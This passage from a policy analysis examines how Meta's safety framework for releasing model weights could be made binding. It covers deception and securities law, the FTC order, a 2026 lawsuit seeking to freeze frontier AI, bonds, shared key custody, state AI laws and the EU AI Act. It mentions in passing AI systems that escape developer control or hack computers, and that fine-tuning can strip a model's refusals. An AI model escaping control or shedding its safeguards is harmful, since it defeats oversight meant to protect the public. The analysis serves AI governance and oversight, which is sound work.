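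The framework and its accompanying reports contain statements that an investigator can check. Meta wrote in October that Muse Spark Open met the framework's thresholds. That statement would be false if records showed that Meta had skipped a required test or that the model had failed one. A rating of "moderate or lower" is a judgement, so the state would have to prove that the officials who gave it did not believe it. Meta could also openly loosen the framework before a release and describe the new version truthfully, in which case the state would have little basis for alleging deception.

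### Investors

Shareholders can sue for securities fraud if a company knowingly or recklessly misstates something important and they lose money when the truth comes out. Zuckerberg spoke to investors about open releases on the July 2025 earnings call. But federal law protects many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, and courts usually dismiss claims based on vague assurances.

In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that an opinion the speaker does not hold is a false statement. The words "we feel" would therefore not protect Meta if it told investors that a model was safe to publish while its leaders privately thought otherwise. In 2023 a federal appeals court let Facebook shareholders sue on a related claim, because the company's filings had described misuse of user data as something that might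 happen when, they alleged, the company knew it already had.

A framework gives investors more precise statements to test in court, but they can recover only their own losses. If Meta's share price rose after a dangerous release and stayed up, they would have no claim, even if the release had hurt many other people.

### How one Facebook promise became enforceable

In 2009 Facebook changed its website so that information some users had marked as private, such as their lists of friends, became public. The FTC charged the company with deception, and Facebook settled without paying a fine. The resulting 2012 order required Facebook to get users' consent before sharing their data more widely than their settings allowed, run a privacy programme, and submit to outside assessments for 20 years. It also barred the company from misrepresenting its privacy practices, which from then on could bring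 civil penalties.

According to the FTC, Facebook went on to let apps collect data about their users' friends, even when those friends had limited sharing to friends, and let financial considerations affect how it enforced its rules against outside developers. The $5 billion penalty in 2019 equalled about 9% of the previous year's revenue, but it came seven years after the order. The settlement also resolved any claim that officers or directors had violated the order before June 12, 2019, so the FTC gave up its chance to penalise Zuckerberg personally for those years.

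The new terms put Zuckerberg at more risk because he must certify to the FTC every quarter that Meta's privacy programme complies, and a false certification exposes him to civil and criminal penalties, according to Help Net Security's *FTC wants Facebook to boost accountability and transparency, imposes $5 billion penalty*. A similar order for AI could require him to certify, before Meta published any model's weights, that the model had passed specified tests. That would be a factual statement under his own name, which a prosecutor could check.

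Meta has resisted further tightening of its FTC order. In May 2023 the FTC voted 3–0 to start a proceeding to modify the order, and proposed barring Meta from launching new products until an outside assessor confirmed that its privacy programme complied. Meta replied that reopening the order would violate its constitutional rights. In the *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2024), the FTC's commissioners decided that they had the authority to proceed. Meta has also argued in court that a federal judge in Washington, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

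A sympathetic government could cancel the order, although Zuckerberg cannot. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* quotes the statute, which lets the agency "alter, modify, or set aside" its own orders at any time after notice and a chance for a hearing. To get an order about AI, the FTC would normally need to accuse Meta of an unfair or deceptive practice, unless Meta volunteered for one.

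### The November 2026 lawsuit

Four nonprofits have taken a legal route that does not depend on any promise. On November 12, 2026, they asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge business practices that break other laws.

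Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. The one most similar to publishing dangerous weights is deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks. The others are developing superintelligence or AI as capable as people, letting AI systems improve themselves, and deploying systems that hack other computers or can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the community's health or safety.

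In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI cite as evidence Zuckerberg's acknowledgment of concerns about "AI misuse related to cybersecurity and biorisk". His remarks help them argue that Meta knows the danger. But the incidents they describe at the start of the complaint involve models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may make an order against Meta harder to justify.

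To sue under this law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat, and the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. If the nonprofits win, the court can order the companies to stop but cannot award damages. By November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no ruling had been reported. Meta declined to comment.

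Freezing several companies' research would be a sweeping order for one judge to make, but courts have imposed narrower remedies on Meta. In August 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered it to put $567 million into remedies for young people's mental health and to change Facebook and Instagram under court supervision for five years, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. The state had argued that Meta created a public nuisance. Meta could carry out that order because it still runs both services, but it could not obey an order to repair copies of a model on other people's computers.

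A lawsuit can also influence a company before any ruling. In September, Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Reuters report.

### What Meta could sign

Meta could adopt any of the measures below without waiting for someone to sue Zuckerberg. As applied to its model weights, all of them are proposals.

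| Device | Parties | Trigger | Judge | Remedy | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to sue | Meta and a government body or nonprofit | Meta prepares to publish weights without a passing result from an outside laboratory | A court | An order blocking the release | Both sides agree to cancel |
| Forfeitable bond | Meta or Zuckerberg, a trustee and a charity | Meta publishes a model that the laboratory rated high-risk | A panel named in the trust deed | The charity receives the money | The parties agree, possibly with a court's approval |
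| Loan or insurance terms | Meta and its lenders or insurers | Meta publishes weights without the laboratory's certificate | The lender or insurer, then a court | Higher interest, early repayment or loss of cover | A waiver, repayment or another insurer |
| Shared custody | Meta and outside keyholders | Any export of weights | The keyholders | Meta gets no usable file to publish | The keyholders consent, or Meta uses another copy |

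In the first three, the laboratory's result replaces Meta's own rating, so Zuckerberg could not escape by choosing a lenient official.

### Giving someone the right to sue

American courts will enforce an agreement to get approval before publishing. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to submit anything he wrote about the agency for review, but in 1977 he published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. In 1980 the Supreme Court made him hand over his profits, but people already had the book. An agreement about model weights would likewise fail to prevent their spread if the party enforcing it sued only after the release. The agreement should therefore require Meta to give notice before a release, perhaps 30 days, and to accept in advance that a court may block the release while it hears the case.

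AI companies have made commitments to public officials before. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its safety committee would have the power to halt a release. OpenAI had a strong reason to agree because the attorney general could have opposed the restructuring, whereas Meta doesn't need comparable permission.

A nonprofit could hold the right instead. To make the contract binding, it would have to give Meta something in return, such as testing the models. A rival AI developer would be a worse choice. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow development. A pact with a competitor to withhold models might invite a similar claim.

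Whoever holds the right, the two sides can ordinarily agree to cancel the contract at any time. A nonprofit might run short of money and accept a donation from Meta, or voters might elect an attorney general who likes open models. Public enforcers already differ widely in the deals they will accept from Meta. Hendrix reports that most states gave up their future claims over Cambridge Analytica for about $459 million as part of a wider settlement in August. New Mexico stayed out of that deal, went to trial and won an order more than 50 times as large.

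Meta could therefore give the same right to several organisations, each able to sue alone, and require all of them to consent to any change. Landowners do something similar when they give a land trust a conservation easement, a permanent right to prevent building on their land. If the owner claimed a tax deduction for the easement, American tax rules generally require a court proceeding to extinguish it, so the owner and the trust cannot simply agree to cancel it. No such rule covers a contract about model weights, but Meta could ask a court to enter the agreement as an order, and any change would then need the judge's approval.

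### How large a bond would have to be

American coal companies must post a bond before they mine. If they leave without restoring the land, the regulator uses the money to pay someone else to do it. A bond against releasing a dangerous model could only deter the release, because no contractor could collect the copies afterward.

Suppose a forbidden release would bring Meta $4 billion in extra business and cost it $1 billion in lawsuits and lost trust, for a net gain of $3 billion. Suppose also that the panel would detect the breach and declare the bond forfeited 60% of the time. A bond of F would then cost Meta 0.6F on average. To deter the release, 0.6F must exceed $3 billion, so F must exceed $5 billion. If the panel were half as likely to act, F would have to exceed $10 billion.

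This assumes Zuckerberg cares only about Meta's profit. He owns about 13.5% of the company, so he bears only that share of anything it forfeits. If he also values publishing the model at $1 billion because he believes in open AI, his total gain is $1 billion plus 13.5% of $3 billion, or about $1.4 billion. A bond posted by Meta costs him on average 0.135 × 0.6F, or 0.081F.

| Who posts the bond | Personal value of release to Zuckerberg | Chance of forfeiture | The bond must exceed |
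|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | None | 60% | $5 billion |
| Meta | None | 30% | $10 billion |
| Meta | $1 billion | 60% | $17.3 billion |
| Zuckerberg | $1 billion | 60% | $2.3 billion |

On these numbers, $2.3 billion of his own money would deter him as much as $17.3 billion of Meta's. The table also shows why a large corporate fine may not deter a founder with strong convictions. If he valued the release at $5 billion, even his personal bond would have to exceed $9 billion to deter him.

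If Zuckerberg releases the model anyway, he loses the bond, but losing it does not make an attack less likely. If there is a 0.5% chance each year that someone uses the model in an attack, the chance of at least one attack over ten years is about 5%. A $5 billion bond could not compensate anyone killed, and it would cover only 1% of the cost of an attack that caused $500 billion of damage.

American courts often treat a contractual payment set far above any plausible loss as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. If Meta made its promise to a nonprofit, the nonprofit might lose nothing measurable when Meta broke it, so a simple agreement to pay the nonprofit $5 billion could be unenforceable. Meta or Zuckerberg could reduce that risk by giving the money to a trustee at the start, on terms that return it if ten years pass without a forbidden release. The trustee should also keep any interest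 earned in the fund, because otherwise Meta would gain by dragging out a dispute.

Meta, the trustee and the charity might still agree to dissolve the arrangement early. State attorneys general supervise charitable gifts and can often object to such a deal in court, which would at least make it public.

### Lenders and insurers

Some companies already borrow on terms that raise their interest rate if they miss an environmental target. The Italian energy company Enel missed its emissions target for 2023, and the rate on some of its bonds rose by a quarter of a percentage point. The same increase on $10 billion of debt would cost Meta $25 million a year, far too little to outweigh the $3 billion gain in the example. Giving lenders the right to demand immediate repayment would be a more serious penalty, but Meta could probably borrow elsewhere. Lenders mainly want their money back, so they might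 also waive the term for a fee if the release looked profitable.

An insurer has a better reason to examine a model, because it would pay for some of the harm. But its losses are capped at the policy limit, so an insurer with $1 billion at stake has much less reason to care whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $500 billion. The nonprofits' complaint cites Anthropic's warning to investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Meta could also drop the policy and carry the risk itself, unless a law or contract required it to stay insured.

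### Keys outside the company

With shared custody, Meta could not publish a usable copy of a model until someone outside the company agreed. The weights would stay encrypted, and no one party would hold the whole key. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir described a way to split a key. In a simplified version, the key is 7 and a computer draws the line y = 7 + 3x. Meta receives the point (1, 10), and two outside keyholders receive (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at the key, 7. Countless lines pass through a single point, so Meta's piece is useless until one of the outsiders adds theirs. The outsiders could combine their pieces without Meta, but they would have no weights to decrypt.

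Meta also needs decrypted weights to run the model for its own users. Some modern chips can keep decrypted data in protected memory and release it only to approved software. The keyholders could approve software that answers users' questions but cannot copy the weights out. Meta could also limit how quickly data leaves the building. Muse Spark Open's 816 billion parameters take up about 1.6 terabytes at two bytes each, so copying them at one megabyte per second would take 19 days, long enough for someone to notice.

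Parts of a system for outside custody already exist. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it was limiting outgoing data and requiring two people to authorise access to model weights. Both people work for Anthropic, so the rule protects against a thief or a rogue employee but does not restrain the company's leaders. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, gives outside volunteers the cards that unlock its most important signing key, and at least three cardholders must take part each time it uses the key. No leading AI developer has publicly given outsiders that kind of control over its weights.

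Under outside custody, Meta must persuade the keyholders before it can release a model, whereas a plaintiff has to discover the planned release and persuade a judge in time. The agreement could require the keyholders to approve any model that passes the outside laboratory's tests, to stop them from blocking harmless models out of excessive caution.

Zuckerberg could still get around the agreement by having Meta keep an unencrypted copy from before custody began, or train a similar model on other computers. The agreement would therefore have to cover every saved version from the first day of training and let the keyholders inspect Meta's data centres. Training a replacement would take months and involve many employees, any of whom might report it.

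The keyholders could also willingly give Meta their pieces of the key. If the contract returned the full key to Meta when it expired, Zuckerberg would only have to wait, so each departing keyholder should pass their piece to a successor whom Meta does not choose. If one outsider's consent is enough, Meta needs to persuade only the more compliant of the two. Requiring both to consent would be safer, especially if they had different reasons to refuse, as a government testing institute and a university that takes no money from Meta might.

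## Laws that make a safety promise enforceable

Unlike a bond, a contract or outside custody, a law binds Meta without Zuckerberg's consent, and he cannot use his voting control of the company to repeal it. California and New York require a developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, and from 2028 Illinois will also require it to hire an outsider to check that it does. The European Union imposes duties that a developer cannot change by editing its own framework. None of these governments has named a capability at which Meta must keep a model's weights private.

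### When a company's own framework becomes law

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to any company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The company must publish and comply with a framework that describes its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, and how it reviews both before deploying a model. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without human oversight, or a model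 escaping control.

Under SB 53, deploying a model includes letting others copy or modify it, so releasing the weights counts as deployment. A developer can disregard the risk from information that people could easily find elsewhere, but only if the other source is not an AI model. Meta therefore could not use this exception by pointing to a Chinese model that gives the same dangerous answers.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, repeats most of these duties. It also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops or deploys a frontier model in the state. The form requires names, addresses and major owners but doesn't require test results, so filing it is closer to registering a business than to getting a licence.

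New York's RAISE Act was much stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version does not contain the ban.

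Both states let a company amend its framework at any time. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Neither state requires advance notice or approval, so Meta could apparently loosen a rule, release a model the next day and publish the new rule four weeks later. But it would have to publish a summary of the model's risk assessments by the time of the release. A model card can serve as this summary, so Meta would not break the law merely by publishing the full evaluation report on Muse Spark Open "soon", as it promised, rather than at release.

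A company can also decide how much of its safety policy to put in the framework that SB 53 requires. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Meta could put modest commitments in its legal framework and keep the ambitious ones in a document that no state enforces.

Both laws restrict what Meta can tell the public about either document. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An attorney general therefore does not have to show that the statement misled a consumer, which was one of the difficulties with deception law. Zuckerberg made his 2024 remark before either law existed, but if he repeated it today while privately planning to ignore test results, Meta could face a fine.

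California also protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state's attorney general. Under Meta's framework, complaints about a model's rating ultimately reach the officials who assigned it. SB 53 requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. Officers and directors receive its reports every quarter, except any that accuse them. In the model of a founder's choices, this raises J, the difficulty of obtaining a convenient finding that an AI model is safe.

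### Does Muse Spark Open count?

The threshold of 10^26 operations may be too high to cover the model Meta released in October. A common estimate of training operations multiplies six by the number of parameters that a model uses at a time and by the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in its training data. The label on Unsloth's copy of Muse Spark Open indicates that it uses only 42 billion of its parameters for each token. To reach the threshold, Meta would have had to train it on about this many tokens:

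**10^26 ÷ (6 × 42 billion) ≈ 400 trillion**

Meta trained one of its Llama 4 models on about 40 trillion tokens, a tenth as many. Later stages of training also count and may have added a lot, but unless they were enormous, Muse Spark Open would fall below the threshold in all three states. Meta's framework could still apply, because it also covers models that match the frontier or exceed Meta's earlier ones in a dangerous area. An attorney general might argue that the duty to comply with a framework extends to every model the framework covers. Meta would answer that the states require a framework only for models above the threshold.

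### What an auditor can add

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed in July 2026, has similar rules on publication and false statements. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework from January 1, 2028, and to hire an independent auditor every year.

Meta would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would need access to experts in frontier model safety and could see unredacted documents. Meta would have to publish the auditor's report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

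The auditor would check whether Meta followed its framework, including whether it ran the tests it had described. This could expose a false rating, which outsiders now have little chance of discovering. The auditor must also assess whether Meta gives the senior people responsible for compliance enough power to do their jobs. If Zuckerberg had overruled an objection to a release from the Director of Alignment and Risk, a good auditor might find out and report it.

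But an auditor has no authority to decide that Meta's thresholds are too lenient, and an annual audit can come many months after a release. John Curran, a Republican state senator, complained that he saw nothing to "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". Lawmakers then tightened the qualifications. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the trade group TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. The objection has some merit where Meta's framework relies on judgement, as it does for biological weapons. An auditor can easily check that a model scored 80% on a test, but it is much harder to judge whether Meta was right to call a remaining risk moderate.

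### Duties that Meta cannot rewrite

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. By the estimate above, Muse Spark Open would pass this threshold if it were trained on about 40 trillion tokens. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold. The developer can argue that the model is not among the most capable, but the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

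The EU AI Act requires the developer of a model that poses systemic risk to test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Meta would still have these duties if it deleted its own framework. However, the Act does not set a level of biological or hacking skill above which a model cannot be released openly. The European Commission would have to decide whether Meta had done enough, and Meta could challenge that decision in court.

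The EU AI Act exempts open-source models only from some documentation requirements and from the need for a representative in the EU, and the exemption ends once a model poses systemic risk. Meta therefore cannot avoid the safety duties by publishing a model's weights. Responsibility does not normally pass to the people who download the weights either, because the Commission treats someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and training away a model's refusals takes far less.

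Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to send the Commission their safety framework and a report on each model. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Act still applies to Meta, which must now persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

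The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act also lets it ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would work for Meta's chatbot but not for weights that people have already downloaded.

Zuckerberg could use the same article to bind himself. If a developer in talks with the Commission offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make those commitments legally binding. Meta could offer not to publish any model that an outside laboratory had rated high-risk after retraining. Once the Commission accepted, neither Zuckerberg nor Meta's board could cancel the commitment alone. This is the closest equivalent in current law to the enforceable agreements that Meta could sign with a nonprofit or a state, and the Commission can impose much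 larger fines than any of the three states can.

### Fines measured against Meta's revenue

Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion. Divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, that is roughly $382,000 a minute.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of Meta's 2025 revenue | Time Meta takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | 0.0005% | 2.6 minutes |
| RAISE Act (New York) and SB 315 (Illinois), first violation | $1 million | 0.0005% | 2.6 minutes |
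| RAISE Act and SB 315, later violations | $3 million per violation | 0.0015% | 7.8 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if higher | 3%, or about $6 billion | 11 days |

New York originally set its maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even $30 million would have been less than 80 minutes of Meta's revenue.

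In all three states, only the attorney general can seek these fines. One release could involve several violations, such as a skipped test and a false statement about it, but California would need about 6,000 violations to match the largest European fine. The New Mexico court reached $25 billion by counting tens of millions of violations of a consumer law. A court would find it harder to count a failure to follow one framework as that many violations.

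In the earlier bond example, Meta gained a net $3 billion from a forbidden release and had a 60% chance of being punished. A $1 million fine would cost it $600,000 on average, far too little to deter it. The maximum European fine would cost $3.6 billion on average, enough to deter a company that cared only about profit. But Zuckerberg's share of that loss would be about $490 million, well below the $1.4 billion he stood to gain in the version of the example where he also believed in open AI.

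### Lowering a threshold on Monday and releasing on Tuesday

Suppose that in 2028, with all four laws in force, Meta finishes a model large enough to fall under each of them. Meta's framework requires a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of questions about biological weapons, but the new model does so only 70% of the time. On Monday, Meta lowers the requirement to 65% and publishes the change with a justification, and on Tuesday it publishes the model's weights.

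If Meta weakened its framework before releasing a model, it would probably be obeying California law, because the model would meet the framework in force on the day of release. Anyone could compare the two versions and see the change, but the attorney general could not fine Meta merely for lowering its standard. Meta would risk a fine if it justified the change dishonestly, for instance by citing new scientific evidence when internal messages showed that managers only wanted to meet a launch date. It would also break the law if it released the model first and weakened the framework afterward.

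The result in New York would be the same unless the state had added to its rules. The office that administers the RAISE Act can consider further reporting and publication requirements, and it might try to require companies to give notice before loosening their frameworks. Meta could argue in court that the resulting waiting period goes beyond reporting.

In Illinois, the auditor would probably conclude that Meta had substantially complied, but could describe Monday's change when assessing the company's internal controls. Employees, journalists and legislators would then have an independent account of the change, perhaps a year after the release.

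In the EU, lowering the requirement would not change Meta's legal duty to reduce systemic risk. The Commission could decide that 65% was inadequate, demand better safeguards and fine Meta if it refused. It would already know about the model, because Meta would have had to report its training. But it might not hear about the new threshold before Monday, and by the time it had evaluated the model, people would have copied the weights.

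The state laws barely raise A, the difficulty of changing a rule instead of breaking it, so larger fines for violating a framework would not help much. The EU's AI Act raises A a great deal, because Meta would have to persuade European governments and the European Parliament to amend the Act to change the underlying duty.

None of the state laws lets an official approve or block a release. A California court might still block one if someone learned beforehand that it would violate Meta's framework. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, such as the Unfair Competition Law behind the November lawsuit. A court order would not help in the Monday and Tuesday case, where Meta broke no rule.

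The Commission has a better chance of stopping a release in advance, because it can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability. Meta might object that the Act does not cover research and development before a model reaches the market. That objection would be weaker if Meta already offered a closed version of the model in Europe, which it might do if it followed the same sequence as with Muse Spark. Meta could also exclude Europeans from the licence, as it did with Llama 4. People in Europe could still obtain copies, but the Commission would have a weaker claim that Meta had put the model on the European market.

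### What the US government can do

As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal law requiring approval for AI releases. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, describes a more informal arrangement. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot easily tell what it expects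 of companies.

Anthropic could withdraw its models because it had kept the weights. To stop an open release, the government would have to act before the upload. Officials could argue that posting weights online is an export, since people abroad can download them, but American export rules generally do not cover software and technical information that are freely available to the public. A January 2025 rule on exporting advanced model weights exempted open weights, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

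The US government has used export controls to restrict dangerous files before. In 2013 the State Department told the Texas group Defense Distributed to take down its plans for a 3D-printed pistol, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. In 2020 the Commerce Department wrote a rule that keeps certain ready-to-print gun files under export control even if someone posts them online. The department could try to write a similar rule for the weights of models above a stated level of danger. Meta would probably argue that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech, as the gun designers argued about their files, and the courts have not settled the question for AI models.

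So export controls might stop Meta, but only if officials knew in time that a model was dangerous. In the essay Meta published in August, Zuckerberg proposed giving the government unfinished models, which would help officials find out. He did not want this access to delay releases, but an agency that saw an unfinished model would have time to discover a dangerous ability and try to block publication.

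Congress has considered giving the government clearer powers. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December, compares three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on the power to block dangerous models, without also setting binding safety standards for developers to meet.
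- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm to others from their models' unintended actions. Most of its measures would start after 18 months.

Schiff's bill would deal most directly with the Monday and Tuesday case, because Meta could not grant itself approval by changing its framework. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act might not apply to a person who deliberately used an open model to make a weapon. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further than all three and ban superintelligent AI, according to Reason. None of these proposals is law, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse.

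### Lobbying and federal override

Meta can try to change the law as well as its own framework. It spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and the $65 million it planned to spend on state politics in 2026 would pay 65 maximum fines under SB 53. One of its political committees supported Democrats in Illinois, but SB 315 still passed there by 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Daily Herald reports that amendments to the bill addressed concerns from Anthropic and others, and that lawmakers delayed its start to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens.

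Lobbying makes a law less reliable, but Meta would find a law much harder to change than its own framework, which two of its officials can amend. To change a law, Meta would need to persuade legislators who answer to voters, usually in public and over several months. The more serious threat to the state laws is that Congress could override all of them with a single statute. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The three proposals in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place, but another bill might not.

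### Zuckerberg's case against delay

Zuckerberg objects that delay could help China. He wrote in August that even a two-month lead in AI is incredibly valuable, and that slowing American releases by a month could put that lead at risk. He therefore preferred close cooperation with the government to a rigid review timeline. He also thought restricting foreign open models would not work, and that the United States should help its own developers compete by removing obstacles such as limits on training data.

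He conceded, though, that if American companies were more than a few months ahead, taking more time to reduce new risks "may lead to safer solutions". This supports a review whose length depends on the danger and the competition, although he did not propose giving anyone the power to require one.

The argument about speed is also much weaker for open weights than for AI in general. Meta can sell a model to customers and use it in its own research while the government decides whether to let it publish the weights. Meta waited six months between launching Muse Spark and publishing a later version. A one-month review of only the open release would have been short by comparison and need not have delayed the chatbot.

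A national law also cannot prevent a developer in another country from publishing an equally dangerous model. The American state laws apply to foreign companies whose models operate there, but an attorney general might struggle to collect a fine in China, and a developer with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt from the main duties. If such a model were already public, keeping Meta's closed would protect people less. But Meta may sometimes be ahead. Constantin reports that in September Alexandr Wang ranked Muse Spark 1.3 above every Chinese model then available. A law that delayed the release of a leading model could keep a new danger from the public until foreign developers caught up, which might give hospitals and software companies time to prepare.

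### Where to draw the line

A legislature might also choose the wrong threshold. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have restricted models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, as quoted in a California State Assembly analysis. A later Assembly analysis described SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch".

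The estimate for Muse Spark Open shows how a computing threshold can miss models it was meant to cover. Computing power is easy to measure before anyone tests a model, but as training becomes more efficient, developers can build a dangerous model with less of it. To account for this, California requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The EU lets the Commission adjust its threshold and designate models below it. Both can correct a mistake, but possibly only after Meta has released a model that the rules should have covered.

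Lawmakers could avoid some of this difficulty by letting Meta set the threshold and regulating how the company changes it. For example, they could require 90 days' notice before a looser rule applied to any open release, while still letting Meta tighten its rules immediately. If Meta lowered the requirement from 80% to 65%, it would have to wait three months before releasing weights under the new rule, while employees, outside scientists and regulators examined its reasons.
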